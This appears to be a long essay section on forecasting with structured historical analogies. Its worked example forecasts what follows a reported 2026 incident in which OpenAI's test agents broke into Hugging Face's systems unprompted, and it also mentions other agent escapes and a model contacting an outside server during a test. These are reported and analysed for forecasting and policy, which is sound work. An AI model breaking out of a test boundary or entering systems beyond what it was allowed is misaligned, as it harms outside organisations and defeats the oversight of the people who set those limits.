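Unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but the dam and sports-player conflicts account for about three-quarters of the net gain. If the method made no difference, the chance of a gain at least this large would be about 4% on Green and Armstrong's one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that analogies make forecasts worse. A two-sided test gives about 9%. The evidence favours the method, but eight conflicts are too few to show how large the benefit is.

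Experts who thought of two or more cases were right 56% of the time, against 38% for those who thought of only one. Among those with two or more, accuracy was 60% when the expert or someone close to them had direct experience of the most similar case. That figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so the true value could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The experts who thought of more cases may also have been better forecasters to begin with, since nobody assigned the number of cases each expert considered. Experts with five or more years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the rest.

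The fixed rule was useful because experts sometimes ignored their own evidence. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that used every analogy instead of only the closest, and these scored 39 or 40%. Perhaps thinking of several cases helps mainly by producing a closer match.

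Experts who discussed the problem with others were no more accurate than those who worked alone (42% correct against 44%), even though the collaborators had more experience and spent longer on the task.

Role-play was more accurate than structured analogies when Green compared forecasting methods on eight conflicts. Students who acted out the parties' roles reached the same decisions as the real parties 62% of the time. Structured analogies were right 45% of the time, and game theorists and unaided experts about a third of the time. So a forecaster who wants to know whether a regulator will fine a lab could ask people to play the regulator, the lab and the victim. To learn what an agent will do, a lab can put the agent itself in a simulated situation, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

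### Later tests

Two later studies report that analogies improve forecasts, but their data only weakly support this. Both used a "semi-structured" version, in which the experts list and rate cases but then make the forecasts themselves, so neither tested the fixed rule.

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two government schemes, one subsidising laptops for students and the other teaching parents about internet safety. The average error was 95% of the true value for unaided experts and 87% for those using analogies, which is 8.4% lower. But the whole gain comes from one of the five questions, about how many weeks it would take for half of the eligible students to join. Without that question, the average error is 65% for unaided experts and 72% for those using analogies.

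Groups did better in the same study. Ten experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then forecast again. Their error was 27% lower than that of unaided experts. Five experts who met in person and pooled their analogies had an error 54% lower than that of unaided experts. But these five were highly expert, and one group answering five questions is very little evidence.

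In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked business students to choose from five answers on how fully a disguised space mission would meet its objectives. They report success rates of 22.64% for unaided judgement and 27.27% with analogies, which fits 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44. If those counts are right, analogies didn't produce more correct answers, and the rate rose only because fewer students took part. Discussion groups scored 57.14%, which fits four groups out of seven. But the same students used all three methods within about a week, and the groups had internet access, so practice or an online search could explain the improvement.

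Green and Armstrong may therefore still be right that collaboration adds little. A sensible compromise is for experts to list cases alone, read each other's lists and then rate the cases alone. This gives them a larger pool of cases without letting one confident speaker set everyone's ratings.

None of these tests involved a cyber incident. The results probably carry over best to questions about how people will respond to one, such as whether a lab will pause its tests, because these, like the conflicts, involve a few parties and a few possible decisions. They are much weaker evidence of how often break-ins will happen or what they will cost. The conflict questions also had no deadlines, which forecasts for a given year need. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a break-in by an AI agent, so the administrator will have to recruit people who have handled a worm outbreak or investigated an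 industrial accident. It is reasonable to expect some improvement over unaided opinion, but not 60% accuracy.

### Similar causes or similar appearances

Two cases have *surface similarity* when they share visible details, such as the kind of machine or organisation involved, and *causal similarity* when the same conditions lead to the same results. A forecast needs causal similarity, but Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) write in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people are mostly reminded of past situations by surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings. Once people have a comparison in front of them, surface similarity has less influence on the conclusions they draw, according to Gentner (1987) in *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*.

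*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) studied what brings a case to mind separately from what makes a comparison sound. In Gentner's theory, a sound comparison depends on shared relations, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as matching objects by the roles they play. For example, a test sandbox and a firebreak look nothing alike, but both are meant to keep something dangerous inside a boundary.

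The best historical comparison for the Hugging Face attack depends on what is being forecast. A computer worm is probably the first that comes to mind, because both involve software breaking into many machines, and it would teach a forecaster more about how quickly stolen passwords lead to further break-ins. Deliberate burning of undergrowth may be a closer match for whether an incident can be stopped. OpenAI could switch off its agents because their models ran on computers it controlled, while nobody can recall a worm that is already copying itself. Forest managers also start something dangerous for a good reason and rely on a boundary, and they can often stop the fire if they notice early that it has crossed.

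The table lists features that could affect the outcome of an agent incident.

| Feature | What to ask about each case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did somebody want the damage? | An attacker who meets a barrier may look for a way around it, while an operator who caused an accident usually wants to help stop it. |
| Ability to spread | Could it reach new systems without further human help? | Damage can keep growing after the first break-in. |
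| Speed | Did it take minutes, days or months? | People may have no time to respond. |
| Common weak points | Did the victims share a supplier, a software flaw or a faulty setting? | One cause can produce many victims, and one repair can protect the rest. |
| Time to detection | How long did it go unnoticed? | Harm continues in the meantime. |
| Who can stop it | Could one operator end it, or did every victim have to act? | Stopping one test is easier than repairing thousands of machines. |

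How much each feature should count depends on the question. Speed matters a lot for forecasting damage but very little for forecasting whether a parliament will pass a law. Experts should also leave out any feature that reveals the outcome. For example, if the question is how long the next break-in will go unnoticed, they should not choose cases by their time to detection, because that choice would determine the forecast.

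A historical case that closely matches the causes of the event being forecast can be much less famous than one that doesn't. *Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014), a collection of essays for US Cyber Command, includes a list of 35 analogies by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. One is the British attack on Italian battleships at Taranto in November 1940, which succeeded because the British had adapted their torpedoes to shallow water. The US Navy didn't learn from it, and a year later its battleships at Pearl Harbor were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. An American planner needed to know about Taranto to judge in 1941 whether torpedo planes could threaten a shallow harbour.

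### Averaging whole reference classes

Forecasters can also use similarity ratings as weights. If *w* is a case's rating and *y* is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the forecast is

probability = (sum of *w* × *y*) / (sum of *w*)

If three cases have similarity ratings of 8, 5 and 3, and the event happened only in the first, the weighted probability is 8/16, or 50%. Green and Armstrong's rule, which uses only the closest case, would predict that the event will happen. The weighted version is more useful for rare events because a single case can only give a yes or a no.

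*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) averages whole reference classes to get a starting probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction by 2070. The classes include the arrival of newly intelligent species, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and serious defects in consumer products. Freitas-Groff weighted the classes equally by default, but gave overlapping ones less weight and sometimes adjusted the weights by intuition. Newly intelligent species got the most weight.

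The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the result depended heavily on how Freitas-Groff averaged them. For extinction within 50 years, the arithmetic mean was about 3.8% and the geometric mean about 0.03%. The highest figures dominate an arithmetic mean, while very small figures pull a geometric mean down sharply. For example, two classes with rates of 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of 5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%.

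The choice of class matters just as much, because the same facts can produce very different base rates. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans spread around the world. If the class of newcomers includes only humans, the extinction rate is 50%. Averaged over the eight species of great apes, the rate is about 6%, and over 450 species of primates it is about 0.1%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a good reason to publish the list, but it only weakly supports the average. One person chose the classes, the weights and what counted as a catastrophe, whereas in structured analogies several people supply the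 cases and the administrator has no say in the ratings.

Reference classes for agent incidents can be closer to the event being forecast, because there are real break-ins to compare. A forecaster who averages several classes should report the result with and without the most heavily weighted one. If the two results are 5% and 40%, readers need to know why that class deserves its weight.

### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

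American officials and commentators have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since 1991. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave the best-known warning in 2012, describing a cyberattack that would kill people and paralyse the country. Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced 25 years of such warnings in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*. The phrase nearly always meant catastrophic physical damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Officials drove the concern, and the news media repeated it uncritically, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack.

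*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines a catastrophe as an event with mass effects, including casualties and destruction, and concludes that no cyberattack has ever met that standard.

Lawson and Middleton argue in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) that the Pearl Harbor analogy also did harm, by drawing attention away from the kind of operation Russia ran against the 2016 US election. They quote James Lewis of CSIS, who compared America's focus on infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. But this criticism relies on hindsight, and officials who had never heard the analogy might also have missed the Russian operation.

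The warnings are more defensible than their critics usually allow. Two essays in the collection by Goldman and Arquilla point out that the real Pearl Harbor attack followed a long decline in relations between the United States and Japan, and that the US Navy had considered a carrier attack on Hawaii in its war games, so the attack was not wholly unexpected. Japan's leaders knew they were weaker and wanted to delay the American response long enough to seize oil supplies and build a defensive line across the Pacific.

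On this reading, the analogy implies that in a serious crisis, a weaker state that wants to seize something nearby may use a cyberattack to disable American military communications and supply for a while. It would want to cause few deaths, because mass casualties would push the United States to fight. This forecast is almost the reverse of the popular version. Peaceful years provide little evidence for or against it, because its conditions were absent. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, Lewis likewise rejects the comparison's implication of mass deaths but accepts the part about stealth.

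Thirty-five years without a catastrophic cyberattack is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of one were 2% a year, a run that long would happen about half the time. At 10% a year, it would happen only about 2.5% of the time. So the record counts against the view that an attack was close, but it is consistent with a yearly risk that is low and still worth preparing for.

The public warnings rarely distinguished a 2% chance from a 10% chance. "Could happen" is true of both, and a warning with no date can never be proved wrong. James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, made a forecast that people could check. According to Pakistan Today's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2013), he told Congress in 2013 that there was a "remote chance" of a major cyber attack on US critical infrastructure within two years, causing long-term, wide-scale disruption such as a regional power outage.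 No such attack happened in those two years, as he had expected, but one correct forecast that a rare event won't happen is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

In 2026 ChinaTalk asked Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests models' hacking abilities, whether swarms of AI agents could finally bring about the predicted attack. Saxe traced that summer's escapes to weak security practices at several labs. He said basic measures would have prevented them given the models' abilities at the time, but might not be enough a year later.

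This evidence concerns accidents during testing, while the Pearl Harbor analogy concerns a state that chooses to attack. Agents might make a large attack cheaper by replacing scarce experts, but they don't obviously change whether a government would gain from launching one. A forecaster who thinks agents make the analogy apply should say which of these conditions has changed.

### Spotting a badly chosen list

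If every expert names the same famous case first, they may be responding to its fame. Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, note that people have used Pearl Harbor and the 9/11 attacks to "add urgency" to calls for action. Axelrod lists motivating people, by fear or inspiration, among the purposes of analogies, along with showing what is possible. An analogy can serve either purpose without showing how *likely* something is. One check is to remove the name and describe only the causes. Pearl Harbor then becomes "a weaker navy, short of oil, strikes a stronger one during a crisis to gain time", which would remind few people of hackers switching off a power grid in peacetime.

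Some cases become known only because they ended badly. A list in which every case has the same outcome can be a sign of this problem. Suppose officials gave 200 warnings and only ten of them, or 5%, were followed by a disaster. Someone who studied only those ten disasters would find a warning before each one and might conclude that warnings are highly reliable. To test an analogy with Pearl Harbor, a forecaster would also need crises in which a weaker state considered a surprise attack and held back. For agent incidents, the equivalent cases are runs in which an agent found a way to escape and didn't use it, or tried to break into a system and failed. These rarely make the news, so forecasters have to ask the labs for them.

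Even a fairly chosen list of cases can be too short. The administrator can check by removing each case in turn and redoing the forecast. If dropping one case changes "probably" to "probably not", the forecast depends on that case. US officials relied on one port, Milford Haven, for the Maine refinery, and it hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

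Ignored differences are harder to find because the forecaster has left them out. A form that lists eight similarities and only one difference deserves suspicion. The cyber Pearl Harbor analogy left out an important difference, which is that hackers can often gain more by stealing quietly than by destroying things. Quartz's *The threat of a cyber Pearl Harbor is a red herring* describes the usual damage as piecemeal hacks, often hidden from the public, and compares the attacker to a spy going through a filing cabinet.

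Any two cases differ in some way, so a reviewer who objects to an analogy should say how the difference changes the forecast. For example, a forecaster might use Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor to estimate how likely a weaker state is to strike first in a crisis. Japan's use of aeroplanes is irrelevant to that estimate, but the attack also united Americans against Japan, and a government that remembers this has a reason to hold back. If reviewers agree that a difference matters but disagree about whether it raises or lowers the forecast, the forecaster should widen the range.

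## Making a forecast from historical cases: a worked example

In this example, a forecaster working on 31 July 2026 wants to predict what will follow the Hugging Face attack over the next 18 months. The attack is the first publicly known case of an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems unprompted. It counts as unprompted because OpenAI had told its models to hack only inside a test.

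The forecaster may use only what was public by that date. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) lists the main documents: the two companies' disclosures and a May paper on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks used in the test. In that paper, the best model solved 157 of the 898 tasks. Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July, so the forecaster knows that the attack is not unique. The forecaster cannot use OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations, which came in September.

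### Worms, reactors and normal accidents

Several writers compare agents with the Morris worm, but for different forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the worm and the Hugging Face attack as accidents that did relatively little harm and gave defenders a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks. It warns against expecting quick results, because the institutions that followed the worm took more than a decade to build. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also call the worm a good analogy for "what might be about to happen", but they are discussing how agents will affect cyberattacks, not accidents in labs.

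Both pieces appeared after the forecaster's cut-off date, though the comparison is older. *Agentic AI Security* (2026), written in March, compares the conditions of 1988 with those of today's agents. In 1988 computers trusted each other, exposed many services to the network and had weak login checks. Agents with access to tools have a similar weakness, because they have no firm boundary between instructions they should obey and data they should only read. This comparison fits agents in ordinary use better than agents in a test.

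The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that complex technology would produce some accidents however well people managed it. The Hugging Face attack may not meet his definition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known ways of restricting agents from outside would have prevented it. In ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher and member of an OpenAI advisory council, calls it an example of negligence. If they are right, ordinary security work could prevent a repeat. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that more capable agents will need better methods than today's, so later accidents could fit Perrow's description more closely.

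Kahn and Forlini (2026) write in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to create enough public pressure for policymakers to act. A forecaster can check that prediction against what followed the real accident.

Some experts find these comparisons misleading. Michael Bailey, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objects to Anthropic's description of small AI models that could copy themselves from device to device. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says such models are "not like a worm or a virus" and points to Mirai, a program that took over everyday devices such as routers and cameras in 2016. Criminals used those devices to knock large websites offline. Bailey expects AI to change who builds such networks, but not what the networks do. Vishal Misra, a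 computer scientist at Columbia University, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the variety of equipment on today's internet is a defence. The Morris worm could attack only two kinds of computer, but in 1988 those made up much of the network.

Another critic, John Thickstun of Cornell University, calls the attack "primarily a public-relations story" in the Hindustan Times article *‘Primarily a PR story’*. If so, comparing it with the worst worms overstates its severity. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport argues that more powerful AI does not make such incidents inevitable, because most highly capable AI systems are predictable and controllable. Labs could then avoid many repeat incidents by building their agents differently.

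### Six cases and what followed them

The forecaster chooses six cases with good records of the 18 months that followed. Because one person chose them, the list probably leans towards famous disasters.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm, a program he intended to measure the size of the internet. A design mistake made it reinfect the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that university experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days and that it did no permanent damage, although a few changes to the program could have made it far worse. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, the cleanup cost between $200 and $53,000 per site.

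Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000, or 10% of the internet, is based on an estimate by staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the worm had infected about 10% of their own machines. Others applied that share to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). Other sites may have had fewer vulnerable machines than MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, or 2 to 5% of the internet. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "thousands of machines", the estimate in *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991).

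Five weeks after the Morris worm, the US government announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. The team began with four part-time workers. Much of the world still had no such team when the Melissa virus struck in 1999, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Within a year of the Morris worm, two smaller worms hit a separate network used by NASA. The internet itself was still vulnerable eight months after the Morris worm, according to the Associated Press's *Plan Sought to Keep ‘Viruses’ From a Computer Network* (1989).

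GAO also warned that prosecution might be difficult, because no federal law specifically made releasing such a program a crime. But a jury convicted Morris in January 1990 under a 1986 computer fraud law. Congress didn't amend that law to cover reckless damage until 1994.

The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use contains 13 major worms over six years, starting with Melissa, which infected about 100,000 systems in March 1999. Individuals with modest skills launched many of them, some apparently to prove that they could. ILOVEYOU, which took one person roughly two weeks to make, came 13 months after Melissa, reached about 50 million systems and corrupted documents.

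Media reports put the damage from two later worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at more than $60 billion each. Halstead and Righetti consider these figures large overestimates, but they think the later decline in worms was real. In 2003 Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular security updates. In 2004 it made updates the default for Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. An effective defence therefore arrived about five years after Melissa.

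Melissa's author pleaded guilty within nine months. Prosecutors in the Philippines dropped their case against the suspected author of ILOVEYOU because the country had no law against what he was accused of. It passed one about six weeks after the worm appeared.

**WannaCry and NotPetya.** The WannaCry worm spread in May 2017 and the NotPetya worm in June, soon after the leak of the tools they used. WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems. NotPetya infected about 670,000 and did roughly ten times as much damage. Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it, even after WannaCry. The US government announced charges against a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in September 2018, but did not announce charges against Russian officers over NotPetya until 2020. The White House published its rules for deciding when to keep software flaws secret,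 but no new law required companies to install fixes.

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. A year later the Chinese broker Everbright and the American bank Goldman Sachs each sent out many mistaken orders in the same week. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in October 2013 under an existing rule. In November 2014, 27 months after Knight's failure, the SEC adopted new rules on trading systems that applied mainly to exchanges.

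**Three Mile Island.** On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. Within nine months the nuclear industry had set up a body to inspect its own plants. The federal regulator fined the company that ran the plant $155,000 and adopted new rules on emergency planning in August 1980. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since. A much smaller accident melted some fuel at a French reactor of a different design in March 1980.

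**The SARS escapes.** The epidemic of the respiratory disease SARS ended in July 2003. That September a student in Singapore caught the virus from a contaminated laboratory sample. In December a researcher in Taiwan caught it after cleaning up a spill, and the World Health Organization issued new safety guidance for laboratories. A few months later two researchers at an institute in Beijing caught the virus, and it spread outside the institute. Nine people fell ill in that outbreak and one died. China issued binding rules for laboratories in November 2004, 14 months after the Singapore case. Singapore passed its own law in 2005.

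The table records what happened within 18 months of the first event in each case.

| Case | Happened again | Ten times worse | New shared body | Charge or fine | New binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hobbyist worms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Abroad only |
| WannaCry and NotPetya | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Knight Capital | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
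| Three Mile Island | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SARS escapes | Yes | No | No | No | Abroad only |

"Shared body" means an organisation created in response that serves a whole industry or network. "Abroad only" means that another country adopted the rule but the country where the first event happened did not. Some entries could reasonably be different. The Beijing outbreak infected nine times as many people as the Singapore case, so a threshold of five times would turn that "no" into a "yes". Counting the French reactor would make recurrence six out of six.

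### Rating the similarities

The forecaster rates each case from 0 (unlike the Hugging Face attack) to 2 (much like it) on six features.

| Feature | Morris | Hobbyist worms | 2017 worms | Knight | Three Mile Island | SARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wanted the damage | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Something dangerous got past a barrier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| It spread without human help | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
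| It moved too fast for people to respond | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Many organisations had the same weakness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One operator could stop it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** | **7** | **8** | **7** | **8** |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Email worms get 1 for spreading because most needed somebody to open an attachment. The 2017 worms get 1 for the barrier because the leaked tools had been secret. OpenAI's agents did not copy themselves as a worm does, so a sceptic might give all three worm cases a lower rating for spreading.

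The totals are similar even though the cases are very different. The Morris worm resembles the attack in its speed and spread, while the SARS escapes resemble it because people were deliberately handling something dangerous behind a barrier that failed. Because the totals are so close, counting all six cases equally would change each of the results below by less than four percentage points, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which cases are on the list, not on their weights.

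### Six statements

Each percentage below is the sum of the similarity ratings for the cases where the outcome occurred, divided by 44, the total of all six ratings. For example, something ten times worse followed the hobbyist worms (rated 6) and the 2017 worms (rated 7), which gives 13/44, or about 30%. The verbal labels follow the US intelligence guidelines, in which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "roughly even" 45 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%.

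| By 31 January 2028 | Cases behind it | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recurrence:** an agent breaks into another outside organisation unprompted, in an incident that begins after 31 July 2026 | All except Three Mile Island | 84% | Very likely |
| **Severity:** such an incident does at least ten times as much damage as the Hugging Face attack | Hobbyist worms, 2017 worms | 30% | Unlikely |
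| **Defence:** companies or a government set up a shared body to respond to agent incidents | Morris worm, Three Mile Island | 34% | Unlikely |
| **Enforcement:** an authority fines or charges somebody over an agent's break-in | All except SARS | 82% | Likely |
| **Regulation anywhere:** an affected country adopts a new binding rule on containing agents | Hobbyist worms, Three Mile Island, SARS | 48% | Roughly even |
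| **US regulation:** the federal government adopts such a rule | Three Mile Island | 16% | Very unlikely |

The forecaster may move a statement by one label, but only for a reason that was on record by 31 July. Only the enforcement statement moves, from "very likely" to "likely". In three of the five cases that support it, the authorities could pursue a person who had deliberately released a worm. In the other two, a regulator already supervised the company. Neither condition clearly held for OpenAI. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation doesn't cover what labs do with their models internally.

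There were reasons both to raise and to lower the probabilities of some of the other statements. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that "we can expect more incidents of this type", but Anthropic had just paused its cybersecurity evaluations. On US regulation, an executive order in June had invited labs to let the government test models before release and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. But on 23 July two members of Congress proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

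The government had also used export controls against Anthropic in June, which showed that it could act without a new rule. Federal control over the labs could therefore grow a great deal even if the statement about US regulation turned out to be false.

The labels look more precise than six cases can justify. If the cases were a random sample, two out of six would be consistent with a true share from 4% to 78%, and five out of six with 36% to almost 100%. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. A careful forecaster would publish these ranges next to the labels.

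### Removing one case at a time

The forecaster then drops each case in turn and recalculates from the remaining five. Sometimes an outcome occurred in all five or in none. Five cases are too few to justify certainty, so the table uses 86% and 14% instead of 100% and 0%. The forecaster gets these figures by adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the five cases, which gives 6/7 and 1/7.

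| Statement | All six | Lowest | Highest | Removals that change the calculated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 84% | 81% | 86% | None |
| Severity | 30% | 16% | 36% | Hobbyist worms or 2017 worms |
| Defence | 34% | 19% | 42% | Morris worm |
| Enforcement | 82% | 78% | 86% | Any except SARS |
| Regulation anywhere | 48% | 36% | 58% | Any |
| US regulation | 16% | 14% | 19% | None |

The forecast of recurrence is the most reliable, because similar failures followed in very different fields. The label on the enforcement forecast changes easily only because 82% is close to the boundary between two labels, and the number itself moves by no more than four points. For new regulation anywhere, "roughly even" means little more than "unknown", because the forecast depends on which cases are on the list. A new rule looks unlikely without the SARS escapes and likely without Knight Capital.

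The forecast for US regulation looks stable, but only one case supports it. After Three Mile Island, a federal agency that already licensed every reactor could write new rules itself. No American agency licenses AI labs, so the accident is a weak precedent for a quick federal rule on agents. The experts who expected a "Three Mile Island for AI" to force policymakers to act would need a case where an accident led to fast regulation even though no regulator existed. The Philippine law passed after the ILOVEYOU worm comes closest, but it made hacking a crime and did not regulate how software companies build their products.

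Removing one case at a time can also miss a problem that several cases share. Three of the six cases involve worms. Removing all three lowers the probability of recurrence to 70% and leaves no case that was followed by a much worse event within 18 months. For anyone who agrees with Bailey that worms are the wrong comparison, the severity estimate therefore has no historical support. Adding Mirai to the original six, with a rating of 6, lowers the probability of regulation anywhere to 42%, or "unlikely". Copycats soon used Mirai's code and its creators pleaded guilty within 18 months, but the best-known law on the security of connected devices, California's, took two years to pass.

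### August to December 2026

This comparison illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Anyone working through the example in December 2026 knows what happened after July, and that knowledge could have affected the choice of cases, the ratings and the wording, even unintentionally. Most of the statements also can't be judged yet, because only four of the 18 months have passed.

The recurrence statement was still open in early December. Several more break-ins became public after July, but all those with a published date had happened earlier. If the statement had covered incidents that *become public* after July, Meta's disclosure would have made it true within a week. In November two senators wrote to the White House about recent AI incidents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Their list included a rogue AI disrupting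 banking services, which might count if the details show that an agent broke in. It also included a Chinese model that tried to contact a server in China during a test, which would not count because the model did not get into anything.

Nothing reported so far clearly meets the severity threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the summer's attacks caused no known harm to ordinary people. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) puts the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale that runs from 0 to 4. Ten times the damage would be hard to measure, so a forecaster could instead use a higher level on that scale as the threshold. There was also a false alarm in November, when a series of outages halted US air travel and disrupted some banking. The country's top homeland security official blamed ageing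 computer systems, not cyberattacks.

On defence, there are proposals but nothing yet like the original CERT. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety group in November, citing the July breach. The group plans to bring experts together quickly after an AI incident, but its purpose is to inform Congress, not to help victims. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a bill for a national board that would investigate major cyber and AI incidents and recommend changes, but could not enforce them. The White House also has a task force on superintelligence. The forecaster should have defined "shared body" in July clearly enough to settle whether this task force counts.

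The closest thing to enforcement is the planned EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October but may not open proceedings until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. An investigation isn't a fine, so this statement is unresolved too. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that two US senators from opposing parties had proposed making the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The proposal suggests that at least some lawmakers doubt existing law is enough, much as GAO did in 1989.

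Congress has produced many bills about AI agents but no law. On 3 September, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported a House bill on security standards for agents. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the same two sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced another bill in November that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review powerful models before release. This review might not prevent another Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was still in pre-release testing.

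The elections of November 2026 made a federal rule more plausible than the historical cases implied. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and one Democrat is rewriting a bill on the most advanced models to require more reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Republicans still hold the White House, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. The forecaster could not have predicted the election result from the six cases, but the date of the vote was known in July and was a good reason to widen the range.

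Even if Congress passes a law by January 2028, the attack may not be the main reason. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill in September, and that people familiar with the talks said the resignation of an Anthropic researcher had largely motivated it. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that the resignation drew far more public attention than the agents' attacks. In that case, the law would still make the statement about US regulation true, but it would be weak evidence that accidents lead to laws.

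## Writing the forecast so that it can be checked

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. They prevent most arguments about a forecast's wording if the forecaster publishes them before anyone knows the outcome. Such arguments had already arisen over the worked example four months after its cut-off date, because the forecaster hadn't said whether a White House task force is a "shared body", or how to measure ten times the damage of the Hugging Face attack.

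The table shows what the criteria need to cover, using the recurrence statement as an example.

| What to fix | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent gets into a system or account without permission, and no person had chosen its real owner as a target |
| Threshold | One system is enough, but failed attempts and edits to public pages don't count |
| Deadline | The agent first gets in between 1 August 2026 and 31 January 2028 |
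| Sources | A public statement by the victim, the agent's developer, a government body or a court, or a news report that quotes one |
| Judge | A named person who did not write the forecast, and a second person to settle disputes |
| What counts against it | No qualifying break-in is public by a stated judging date, even if people suspect one |

The last row is easy to forget, but without it a forecaster can explain away a year with no reported break-in by saying that one probably happened in secret.

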